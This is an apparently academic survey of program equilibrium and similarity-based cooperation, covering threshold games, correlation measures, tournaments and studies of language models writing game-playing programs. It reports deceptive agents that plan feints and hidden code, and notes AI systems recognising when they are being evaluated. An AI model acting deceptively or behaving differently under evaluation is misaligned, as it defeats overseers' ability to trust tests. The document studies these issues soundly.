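Comparing texts, searching for proofs and running simulations all require the opponent's complete source code. Agents often know much less about each other, perhaps only that they are alike in some respects. Learning even a single number about each other can be enough for them to cooperate, provided that a player who switches to a less cooperative program also changes what her opponent learns.

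### A game in which each program receives one number

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) replace the opponent's text with a measure of how different the two programs are:

```
def difference_game(p, q):
    d1, d2 = difference(p, q)
    a = p(d1)
    b = q(d2)
    return payoff(a, b), payoff(b, a)
```

Each player submits a policy, which turns a number into an action or a probability of cooperating. The function `difference` compares the two policies and gives each its input number, which may include random noise. A mediator could supply the number, or the agents might be able to see that they came from the same code base.

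Suppose every policy cooperates if the player's number is at most some threshold, and otherwise defects. Policies then differ only in their thresholds, so the gap between the two players' thresholds is a natural measure of how different their policies are. Each player's number is this gap plus her own random draw between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, neither number can exceed 1, so both always cooperate. The table shows what happens if player 2 keeps a threshold of 1 and player 1 changes hers.

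| Player 1's threshold | Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100% | 80% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

When player 1 lowers her threshold by 0.1, her number also rises by 0.1, so her chance of cooperating drops by 0.2, while player 2's drops by only 0.1. But her own cooperation lowers her payoff by 1 and player 2's raises it by 3, so she gains 0.2 and loses 0.3. Raising her threshold also widens the gap, and she gains nothing in return.

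It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to use a threshold of 1. Any other shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, and each player then cooperates with a probability equal to the threshold. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this holds whenever a player gains at least twice as much from the other's cooperation as they lose by cooperating themselves. Players whose thresholds are 0 or less never cooperate, and they are in equilibrium too.

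Unlike CliqueBot, a policy with a threshold of 1 is exploitable. It loses 0.5 on average against a player with a threshold of 0.5, who never cooperates. That player gets 1.5 but could have had 2, so the policy still deters exploitation.

This tolerance requires the noise. Without it, a player with a threshold of 0.4 could face one with a threshold of 1, defect because the gap is 0.6, and still receive cooperation. The only cooperative equilibrium would be a shared threshold of 0, which amounts to CliqueBot's rule of cooperating only with an exact match. With noise, lowering the threshold always makes the opponent a little more likely to defect.

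The shape of the noise matters but its amount doesn't, because doubling the noise doubles the equilibrium thresholds. If the noise has no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, no equilibrium is fully cooperative. If each player gains exactly twice as much from the other's cooperation as they lose by cooperating themselves, then with normally distributed noise each can cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium.

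Oesterheld and colleagues also consider players who can use a trick that sometimes makes the opponent's policy receive a false difference of 0. Suppose only player 1 can do this, and player 2's policy receives the true number with probability s. With the payoffs used here, if player 1 lowers her threshold by a small amount x, she still gains 2x but now loses only 3sx. Cooperation therefore breaks down if the trick works more than a third of the time.

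### Which outcomes a difference measure can support

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a counterpart to Tennenholtz's folk theorem. For any strategies that give each player at least her threat value, some difference measure makes those strategies an equilibrium outcome. To prove this, they pick one policy for each player and define the difference as 0 if the players submit exactly those two policies, and 1 otherwise. Each policy follows the agreed strategy when it receives 0 and punishes the other player when it receives 1.

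The proof has the measure, rather than the programs, make CliqueBot's comparison. It shows that one bit of information is enough, but that bit need not describe similarity in the ordinary sense. For example, the theorem covers an agreement in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time, for payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5. The two policies differ, yet the measure puts them at distance 0 from each other and each at distance 1 from its own copy.

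A second theorem excludes such measures. It requires three things of the measure:

1. It treats the two players symmetrically.
2. No policy appears closer to a given policy than an exact copy does.
3. Whatever strategy a player wants to carry out, she can do so with a policy that looks as different as possible from her opponent's.

In some symmetric games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff. In these games, any equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every other equilibrium gives both the same payoff. So does any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without harming the other.

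In the lopsided agreement, for example, player 1 gets 0.5 but could submit a copy of player 2's policy instead. If that policy cooperates more with opponents more similar to itself, two copies of it will each cooperate at least half the time and get at least 1. Player 1 would gain by switching, so the agreement is not an equilibrium under such a measure.

The theorem fails if the players have something else to settle once they cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a game in which cooperating players also have to decide who gets a payoff of 3 and who gets 1. Similarity can lead them to cooperate, but both divisions remain equilibria.

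### Training neural networks to use the number

To test whether learning agents could find such equilibria, Oesterheld and colleagues built a prisoner's dilemma in which each action is a function from ten numbers to three. One fixed function represents full cooperation and another represents full defection, but a player can choose any other function, whether or not it lies between these two. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The policies were neural networks with about 9,000 parameters. Each network also received as input its difference from the other network, which the researchers calculated by averaging the distance between their outputs on 50 test points and adding noise.

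The networks then took turns, each adjusting its parameters to do better against the current version of the other. All 26 runs that began with random networks ended in essentially mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. A network gains nothing by responding to the difference unless its opponent already does, and a random network almost never does.

In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well both against a copy of itself and against random networks. This taught the networks to cooperate when the difference was small and defect when it was large. After the networks in each pair trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs still cooperated partially. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, slightly closer to full cooperation than to full defection. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, as expected from the theorem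 about equal payoffs.

These networks had cooperated almost fully before they met, but they quickly unlearned some of that cooperation. Random opponents are also easy to tell apart from copies, so the preliminary training may not prepare a network for a skilled defector. The researchers also tried a method called LOLA, in which each network's training accounts for the other's learning. It sometimes produced cooperation without the preliminary training, but often failed when they repeated a successful run with different random starting values.

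### Comparing the steps of two computations

Unlike the difference game, functional decision theory needs a theory of why two programs act alike, because its agents treat some other computations as depending on the same logical facts as their own. The LessWrong post *Logical Correlation* notes that there is no established way to estimate the strength of this link. It proposes a formula for Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write a tape one cell at a time.

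The formula takes two programs that halt, records each one's tape after every step, and compares the records backwards from the end:

```
score = d(outputs) + 1 − exp(−S)

S = γ  × d(tapes 1 step before the end)
  + γ² × d(tapes 2 steps before the end) + ...
```

Here d is a distance between strings, such as the number of bits that differ, and γ is a discount that gives earlier steps less weight. The sum stops at the end of the shorter record. A lower score means a closer link, and a program compared with itself scores 0.

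Suppose P and Q both start with 01 on the tape and finish with 11. P waits one step and then changes the first bit, while Q changes it first and then waits one step.

| Steps before the end | P's tape | Q's tape | Bits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 01 | 01 | 0 |
| 1 | 01 | 11 | 1 |
| 0 (output) | 11 | 11 | 0 |

With a discount of 0.5, S is 0.5 × 1, so the score is 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 0.39. The earlier steps always contribute less than 1 to the score, so two programs with the same output score less than 1, and two with different outputs score at least 1.

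Comparing earlier steps is meant to separate programs that agree for the same reasons from programs that agree by coincidence. According to the post, an agent has little influence over a program that reaches the same answer by a completely different route, because a slight change in the input could make their answers diverge. But the formula uses only one run of each program. Two programs that go through identical tape states on one input score 0, even if they have different instructions for another input and so are not functionally equivalent.

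The formula has the opposite problem with mirror-image programs, which it puts too far apart. Suppose one program fills three empty cells with 1s from left to right, and another does the same from right to left. The first program's tape goes through 100 and 110, and the second's through 001 and 011, before both reach 111. The tapes differ by two bits at each of the two intermediate steps, so S is 1.5 and the score is 0.78. This puts the two programs much further apart than P and Q.

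The score also depends on the details of the machine. If the machine needed one extra step to halt, the difference between P and Q would lie two steps before the end, and their score would fall from 0.39 to 0.22 even though neither program's method had changed. Yudkowsky and Soares's two calculators of different design would probably score close to 1, the highest score possible for programs with equal outputs, although both are certain to give the same sum.

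A second formula in the post is meant to compare how the programs work instead of what is on their tapes. For each cell at each step, it estimates how much flipping that cell would affect a given bit of the output, averaged over the possible combinations of other flips. It then rearranges one program's cells to match the other's as closely as possible, which solves the mirror-image problem. But allowing any rearrangement can make quite different programs look alike, and the formula still counts two programs as different if they compute the same two halves of an answer in opposite orders. It also takes a lot of computation, because n cells have 2ⁿ combinations of flips and each combination requires another run.

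A commenter on the post asks why the measure should be a distance, since correlations can be negative. An opponent that always does the opposite of what you do is as predictable as a copy, but the best choice against it is different. You get 3 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. The formula gives a score of at least 1 both to this opponent and to an unrelated program that acts differently on one occasion.

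### Deviations that the opponent cannot detect

Duclaux and colleagues model partial information in a way that does not depend on a machine's internal steps. Each program receives a belief that assigns a probability to every program the opponent might have submitted. A rule called a transparency map determines which belief the opponent receives about each program. If the map always puts all the probability on the true program, the game is an ordinary program game.

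A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever belief her program receives, she can switch to one that takes the action she prefers and still produces the same belief in her opponent. The proof that pure program equilibria then yield only the original game's pure equilibrium outcomes, when both players have such deviations, goes as follows:

1. Take any pure program equilibrium, and suppose player 1 would do better with some other action against the action that player 2 takes.
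2. Player 1 has a replacement program that takes the better action and produces the same belief in player 2's program.
3. Player 2's program has no other information about player 1, so it acts as before.
4. Player 1 therefore gains by submitting the replacement, which is impossible in an equilibrium.
5. So player 1's action must already have been a best reply to player 2's. By the same argument, player 2's action was a best reply to player 1's, and the two actions are an equilibrium of the original game.

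Conversely, the players can reproduce any pure equilibrium of the original game by submitting programs that ignore their beliefs and always take the equilibrium actions.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only pure equilibrium outcome even if just one player has undetectable deviations. The first four steps show that that player defects. The other player must then defect too, because cooperating would give her −1, and she can guarantee herself at least 0 by always defecting.

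A game described by Oesterheld and colleagues illustrates the theorem. Each player chooses a tag from 1 to 100 and a policy that responds to the other player's tag. A player can change her policy without changing her tag, so both players defect in every equilibrium. The threshold game avoids this because a player cannot lower her threshold without changing the number that her opponent's policy receives.

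Testing a program leaves a similar gap if the opponent learns only how it acts on sample inputs, because a player can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and defects on all others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters such programs only if the programs cannot tell a test from the real interaction. They note that the same concern arises with AI systems that recognise when they are being evaluated.

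Counting programs can show that a player has no undetectable deviations. For a player to have them in the prisoner's dilemma, each belief she can produce in her opponent must come from at least two programs, one for each action. So if the list has eight programs and she can produce more than four beliefs, she has no undetectable deviations. Ruling them out does not guarantee cooperation, since the beliefs may still reveal too little.

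### How much transparency cooperation needs

To find out how much is enough, Duclaux and colleagues adapted their eight programs to act on beliefs. An adapted program adds up the probabilities of the possible opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed level, called its caution. The adapted DupocBot can be exploited, unlike the original. With a caution of 0.8, it cooperates if it assigns a probability of 0.85 to programs that would cooperate with it, even when the actual opponent is DefectBot.

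The beliefs were centred on the true program and gave more probability to programs close to it. The researchers tried two measures of closeness. Behavioural distance is the number of programs on the list against which two programs act differently. Syntactic distance is the number of edits needed to turn the structure of one program's source code into the other's, divided by the size of the larger program.

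Transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average, from 0 to 1. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so a signal with a transparency of 0.48 removes about 1.4 bits on average. The table shows the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium was found.

| Caution | Signals based on behaviour | Signals based on source code |
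|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection also remained an equilibrium. The results assume that DupocBot cannot find the long proofs needed in its two undecided matches. If it can, cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but for the more cautious programs it also appears in ranges of low transparency separated by gaps.

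### What a small distance guarantees

The measures need different information, and closeness means something different under each.

| Measure | Information needed | What closeness guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between thresholds, with noise spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Both thresholds | The players' chances of cooperating differ by at most the gap |
| Score from the steps of two computations | Complete records of both runs | The same output in those runs, if the score is below 1 |
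| Behavioural distance | Each program's action against every program on a list | The same action against most of the list |
| Syntactic distance | Both source codes | Nothing about actions |

The guarantee for thresholds depends on the noise. Without noise, thresholds of 0.010 and 0.004 differ by 0.006, but the first player cooperates and the second defects. The guarantee from the computation score is exact but of little use for prediction, because anyone with the complete records already knows the outputs. Syntactic distance guarantees nothing, because two small edits can swap C and D at the end of a long program and reverse what it does.

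Behavioural distance seems a better measure, but it can mislead when the two programs play each other. According to the payoff table for the eight programs, DupocBot and CupodBot act differently only against DBot and EBot, which are DupocBot's two undecided matches. If DupocBot can find the proofs it needs there, it cooperates in both, as CupodBot does, and the distance between the two programs is 0. They are then equivalent within the class of eight programs, which includes both of them, yet DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when they play each other.

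The two programs receive different inputs when they meet, so there is no contradiction. DupocBot reads CupodBot's text, against which both programs defect, while CupodBot reads DupocBot's text, with which both cooperate. Exact copies avoid this problem because they receive the same text.

### Acting on a similarity score

An agent might also receive a similarity score without knowing how the other agent will use it. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) treats the score b as the probability that, if one player changed strategy, the other player would make the same change. Otherwise, the other player keeps her original strategy.

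Suppose both players plan to cooperate, for a payoff of 2 each. If one player defects instead, the other also defects with probability b, so the defector's expected payoff is 3(1 − b). Cooperation is therefore stable when b is at least 1/3, and above 1/3 it is the only equilibrium. Lewis's condition that the average chance of a match must exceed 2/3 gives the same threshold. A match is certain if the player cooperates and has probability b if she defects, so the average is (1 + b)/2, which exceeds 2/3 when b exceeds 1/3.

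Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that this argument will not persuade a causal decision theorist who regards the similarity as mere correlation. In the difference game, however, causal reasoning is enough, because changing one's policy changes the number given to the opponent's policy.

Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a similarity score and asked them to play a single prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% and switched to always cooperating at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. The researchers then told five of the models where the score supposedly came from, and some of these sources were comparisons of random die rolls and coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified the scores from random sources as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

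The effect of real similarity scores depended on the questions used to compute them. Scores based on how often the models gave the same answers to a difficult academic exam were low, and the models nearly always defected. Scores based on moral dilemmas or personality tests led the same models to cooperate most of the time.

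## Program games played by human and language-model authors

Two CliqueBots cooperate, and so do two FairBots, but entrants in a real contest may submit neither. In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a prisoner's dilemma tournament for readers of the online forum LessWrong. Entrants wrote their programs in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. A program that crashed or ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if facing a defector. Each of the 21 entries played every other entry once.

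According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013), the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) treats this as a sign that attempts to analyse the code had failed badly. But luck played a large part. When one reader reran the tournament 100 times, the three random programs came third, sixth and seventh on average.

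| What the program did | Points in the tournament | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated only with CooperateBots, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| Simulated its opponent, but defected in every match | 34 | 36.15 |
| Defected 80% of the time, at random | 39 | 34.95 |
| Tossed a fair coin (two entries) | 38, 36 | 32.03, 32.48 |
| Simulated its opponent, but sometimes crashed | 25 | 26.55 |
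| Always cooperated (three entries) | 24, 28, 26 | 26.12, 26.06, 26.10 |
| Searched its opponent's text for words such as "eval" | 20 | 24.24 |

The entry with the best average, by an entrant called Quinn, exploited programs that tested whether their opponent would cooperate with a CooperateBot and, if so, cooperated with that opponent. The sample program in the rules worked this way, and several entrants used similar tests. The nine-second wait in Quinn's program also meant that any opponent that ran it twice without a timeout would exceed the ten-second limit.

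The four longest programs simulated their opponents and set their own time limits for doing so. One of them copied its opponent's simulated action, but only if the opponent also seemed to be running proper simulations. Its author had expected many such opponents, yet the program defected in all 20 matches. Another crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran code, because its author's replacement for Scheme's `eval` command did not accept all the inputs that other entrants gave `eval`. Simulation also works poorly against a program that tosses a coin, since it may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the match.

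CliqueBot had little chance in this tournament. Mennen allowed one entry per person, banned copying and did not match programs against themselves. Three entrants did submit identical programs, but these were the CooperateBots. The prize went to the highest score, so entrants could also gain by lowering other people's scores. Quinn's wait could lower an opponent's score by a point without raising Quinn's. Program equilibrium assumes players who care only about their own payoffs, so the tournament is weak evidence about whether such players would find a cooperative equilibrium.

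### Programs written by language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether language models can predict a program's behaviour from its source code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a Python library and asked 12 models whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. A strategy that does so is equivalent to CooperateBot when the class of opponents contains only CooperateBot.

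The best model, o4-mini, was correct on 87.6% of the programs. Replacing nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string lowered its accuracy only to 84.2%, so it was not just recognising well-known strategies by name. Weaker models improved greatly when asked to reason step by step before answering. Mistral Small, for example, rose from 40.2% to 79.7%. The models were less accurate on programs that used random numbers.

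The researchers used only one model, Kimi K2, for the games. Two agents running this model each wrote a Python program to play a ten-round match of the prisoner's dilemma. Between matches, they saw each other's code and the results and wrote new programs, playing ten matches in total. During a match, each program could also read its opponent's current code. The agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players pick up red and blue coins on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2.

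The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible and without deception, and a third group to mislead the opponent wherever that helped. Another model, GPT-4o, then classified how each new program related to the opponent's previous one, and labelled only 9.9% as independent of it. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. The deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit weaknesses, and only they often wrote feints, which are programs designed mainly to mislead. The agents told only to maximise their score mixed defence and exploitation.

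A plan to deceive did not always produce deceptive code. One agent in the Coin Game planned a program that would predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It intended to hide this by labeling the code a "slightly improved greedy heuristic" and adding a decoy function. The finished program contains neither the label nor the decoy, partly because the coding instructions forbade comments. Anyone who reads it can see the prediction step. GPT-4o read the agents' plans as well as their programs, so its count of feints may include some that would not have misled anyone.

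The deceptive agents also did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. All three types did best against cooperative agents, though the cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types. The researchers then modelled a population in which a type's share grows when it earns more than the average. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over whatever the starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents, depending on the starting mix.

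Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe these outcomes as approximate program equilibria, but they do not closely match Tennenholtz's definition. The competing types were instructions to Kimi K2, each of which produced many different programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs examined their opponents' code much less after the first match. The agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which needs only the history of play. With this experiment's payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation and 5 for defecting on a cooperator), two tit-for-tat programs earn 30 each over ten rounds. Either player could earn 32 by submitting a program that defects only in the last round, so the pair is not an equilibrium. Two CliqueBots that cooperate throughout would be an equilibrium.

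The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. In ten matches of 20 rounds, these programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, they did so again 305 times out of 306. But the researchers had also suggested cooperating at first and using tit-for-tat if the code comparison was inconclusive. Two programs that did only this would have cooperated in every round, so the high rate does not show that the programs recognised each other as similar.

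### Strategies written in English

In Glass's open-strategy dictator game, each player's strategy is a short text rather than code. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with the other or takes them all. A language model reads both texts and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. A player who receives v units gets a payoff of ln(1 + v).

Each pair of players meets twice, swapping roles. If both share, each gets 6.87 in total, and if both take, each gets 4.11. If one takes and the other shares, the taker gets 7.55 and the sharer gets 3.43. Each pair of meetings is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the nine strategies and their total scores, which include each strategy's match against a copy of itself.

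| Strategy | Shares with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators that are not overly generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Strategies that show norms of reciprocity | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | Strategies that seem kind or cooperative | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | Strategies whose copies would share with one another | 55.6 |
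| Intelligence | Strategies that respond to the recipient in a non-trivial way | 52.9 |
| Generous | Everyone | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 40.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions. When Glass gave the same texts to two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus on 79 decisions and Claude Fable 5 on 78. Even so, the texts alone do not always determine the outcome. Mirror is Copy-Now in English, so two Mirrors could consistently both share or both take. Opus reasoned that they would share, because reciprocal strategies such as tit-for-tat cooperate when they meet. Glass acknowledges that this answer is not logically necessary but defends it as what someone writing such a strategy probably intended. Opus therefore chose between the two outcomes using a rule from outside the texts, which two Copy-Now programs do not have.

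Two strategies that reward cooperation can still fail to cooperate with each other. The Cooperation coalition takes from anyone who shares with takers, including Generous. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous, so Chivalry and the Cooperation coalition take from each other. Glass also modelled populations under strong selection. About 80% of random starting populations ended up divided among Mirror, the Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator. In the rest, Chivalry and Generous survived. Nearly everyone shared in both outcomes.

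Anti-exploiter and Universalizability made the same choice as each other against each of the nine strategies, and each of the nine made the same choice against both. Glass calls such strategies behaviourally equivalent, but these two are equivalent only within the class of nine. They would respond differently to a CliqueBot written in English as "share only with exact copies of myself". Universalizability would share with it, because CliqueBot's copies would share with one another. Anti-exploiter would take, because its text requires the other strategy to share "with more than just copies of itself".

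### Judging equivalence without a proof

A player could use a language model to recognise programs equivalent to her own, but the model will make mistakes. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. The best model, o3-mini, judged 78.0% correctly. The best score was 91.5% on the easiest pairs, which differed only in variable names, and 62.3% on graphics-processor programs that a compiler had restructured.

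The models often mistook a large difference in appearance for a difference in function. On the graphics programs, o3-mini recognised 90.5% of the inequivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. It could also miss a small change that mattered. It judged two programs equivalent even though the researchers had introduced a bug into one by deleting a command that made parallel computations wait for one another.

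*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) used programs that people had written for programming contests in C++, Java and Python. It treated two programs as equivalent if both had passed all of the contest's tests. The best of the nine models tested, o4-mini, recognised 80–85% of equivalent pairs and 83–93% of inequivalent ones, depending on the languages. Mistral 7B judged almost every pair equivalent, so it recognised almost none of the inequivalent ones.

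Harder problems made o4-mini less accurate on both equivalent and inequivalent pairs. Between the easiest and hardest problems, the share of pairs it accepted as equivalent fell from 83.0% to 54.2% for equivalent pairs and rose from 5.5% to 33.3% for inequivalent ones. When the researchers tested it three times on each of 900 pairs, it changed its answer on 18% of them. They then gave 81 pairs that it had repeatedly misjudged to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three models misjudged the same 24. The researchers examined 72 of the cases closely and attributed 17 of the apparent errors to problems with the labels.

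Error rates like these could undermine cooperation. Suppose a program cooperates whenever the model judges the opponent's program equivalent to it, and the opponent uses a rewritten version of that program. If the model accepts such rewrites with probability h, each player gets 2h on average. A defector that the model wrongly accepts with probability f gets 3f on average.

| o4-mini's error rates on | A rewritten cooperator gets | A disguised defector gets |
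|---|---|---|
| The easiest problems | 1.66 | 0.17 |
| The hardest problems | 1.08 | 1.00 |

At the error rates for the hardest problems, submitting a disguised defector earns almost as high a payoff as cooperating. The real risk is probably greater, because the faulty contest programs were honest attempts at correct solutions. Someone who wants to exploit the player can write many versions of a defector, test them on the same model and submit one that the model misjudges.

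Newer models can often support their judgement with a proof that software can check. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, gave five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5, 200 equivalent pairs in two small languages with unfamiliar syntax. Every model gave the right verdict on at least 66% of the pairs when it could argue in its own words. Individual models produced acceptable proofs for 36% to 94% of the pairs. When the models could revise steps that the checker flagged as faulty, the overall rate of acceptable proofs rose from 56.4% to 80%, and the two strongest models exceeded 97%.

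In one example, Opus 5.5 correctly judged two programs equivalent but gave a faulty argument. Both programs calculate an image one pixel at a time and reset the variables x and y to zero between pixels, the first at the end of each pixel and the second at the start of the next. Opus claimed that x and y have the same values in both programs whenever both return to the top of the main loop. In one run, they are 0 and 0 in the first program at that point, but 5 and 0 in the second. When it had to write a checkable proof, Opus replaced the claim with one that covered the moment between the two resets.

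All 200 pairs were equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have been right every time. The verdicts therefore do not show how often these models would accept a disguised defector. A proof is safer than a verdict because a sound checker rejects every attempted proof of a false equivalence. Letting the models check their own claims would weaken this protection. Wang and colleagues found that the models accepted 27 of 411 claims that an automatic solver refuted.

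Suppose a player's program cooperates with its own copies, and with any other opponent only if it has a checked proof that the two programs are functionally equivalent. Her program cooperates when given its own text, so an equivalent opponent given that text also cooperates, and her program cannot be exploited. If the model fails to prove equivalence, the only harm is that her program doesn't cooperate with an equivalent one. If the model failed as often as the models in this test did without feedback, her program would fail to cooperate with between 6% and 64% of equivalent programs.

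## From programs to people, organisations and neural networks

Nobody has written down the program that a person or a company runs, if there is one. A language model does have a program, but the model's behaviour also depends on a prompt that its opponent may never see. Applying a theorem about programs to agents like these requires defending five claims about them.

| Claim about two real agents | What the program results supply | What they assume |
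|---|---|---|
| Each agent runs a definite program | Nothing | The program is the text that the player submitted |
| One language can express both programs | Two FairBots in different languages cooperate if a common base system describes both | Someone has fixed what each text means |
| The programs act alike on the inputs they receive | Ways to compare texts, formulas, or play against a list of opponents | Both complete programs are available |
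| The agents know this | A matching text, a proof or a finished simulation | Each agent reads the other's true source code |
| It gives them a reason to cooperate | Equilibria in which switching to another program changes the opponent's action | The opponent's program responds to the text |

### Whether a physical agent runs a definite program

In a program game, the rules specify which text is the player's program and which interpreter gives it meaning. A brain has no specified interpreter, and MacAskill (2019) argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is therefore no fact about which algorithm a brain runs.

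MacAskill's example is a pair of calculators, one ordinary and one from a foreign country. They are identical except that the foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. Asked for 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator displays 7336 and the foreign one −7336. If the minus sign means the same in that country as it does here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of the sum, so the two run different algorithms. If people there write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, the two run the same algorithm in different notation. In MacAskill's view, nothing about the machines themselves determines which description is right.

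Functional decision theory depends on which function a physical process computes, because its agents disregard mere statistical correlations and count only those that arise because another process computes the same function. If it is a matter of interpretation whether a copy runs the agent's algorithm, then so is whether she should cooperate. MacAskill adds that most accounts of physical computation let a process run many algorithms at once, because there are many ways to match its physical states to the states of an algorithm. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, she would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different decision. Evidential decision theory avoids this difficulty because it needs only a correlation between two actions, whatever produces it.

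The payoffs remove some of the ambiguity. If one machine cooperates by lighting a green lamp and another by lighting a red one, the lamps' effects on the payoffs establish that both have cooperated. But the payoffs only determine which outputs count as the same. Functional decision theory must also distinguish a copy from a machine whose outputs match by coincidence, which requires some account of the processes inside the machines.

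Yudkowsky and Soares wrote before MacAskill and do not discuss his objection. They call the link between two systems that compute the same function "subjunctive dependence", and say in a footnote that they are agnostic about what computations ultimately are. They give the example of aliens who discover arithmetic independently, whose calculators would agree with ours without a common cause. Two calculators that both happen to be pink have no such link, because if the buyer of one had chosen green, the other would still be pink. These examples make the distinction plausible but do not provide a test for harder cases. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that a full version of the theory will need an account of when two algorithms are similar.

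In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski, who defends this family of theories, says its rivals have the same problems. Evidential decision theory, for instance, has trouble with an agent that is a computer program and can prove too much about its own actions. A defender can also treat judgements about shared algorithms as part of an agent's beliefs, like prior probabilities, which two reasonable people may set differently, so the theory needs no objective fact about algorithms. But the two agents might then disagree about whether they are copies, and the one who thinks they are would cooperate and get −1.

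The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, raises an objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that applies even if every agent has a definite decision function. He argues that the theory requires an agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood, namely that the function returns something it does not return. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods to derive a contradiction, from which everything follows. By that reasoning, if the function had returned D, the copy would have both defected and cooperated. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, likewise counts the lack of a theory of such suppositions among the main challenges to the view.

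Yudkowsky and Soares called this difficulty technical rather than philosophical, noting that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. The comparison holds while the agent has not yet worked out what she will do, but it helps less once she knows. The program `copy_game` avoided the problem because it took the policy as an argument. A brain has no place to insert another policy, and no listing shows where else in the world the same policy occurs.

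Schwarz suggests supposing "I am the kind of agent who cooperates here", which involves no contradiction because some possible agents are of that kind. But he rejects the theory's advice and thinks it rational to defect against a twin. To build agents that do well in such games, he would keep causal decision theory and make the agents care about each other. If the other player cooperates, an agent who values both players' payoffs equally counts cooperating as 4 and defecting as 2. If the other player defects, she counts cooperating as 2 and defecting as 0. Cooperation is better for her in both cases, so nobody has to decide whether the two players run the same algorithm.

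### Agents as parts of a larger program

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) avoid impossible suppositions by treating the whole universe, including the agent, as a single program. The agent does not know which universe it is in, so it is also uncertain about its own policy. It predicts its own actions along with everything else it will observe.

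Suppose such an agent is about to play the prisoner's dilemma and thinks that it lives in one of four kinds of universe:

| The agent's action | The other player's action | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | 0.4 |
| C | D | 0.1 |
| D | C | 0.1 |
| D | D | 0.4 |

To evaluate cooperation, the agent considers only the universes in which it cooperates. The other player cooperates in 80% of these, so cooperation is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. In the universes where the agent defects, the other player cooperates only 20% of the time, so defection is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The agent therefore cooperates. It reaches this decision by comparing universes it considers possible, without asking what would happen if a fixed function returned a different value. This is evidential decision theory, which requires each action to have a probability above zero. The agent's uncertainty about its own program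 ensures that this requirement is met.

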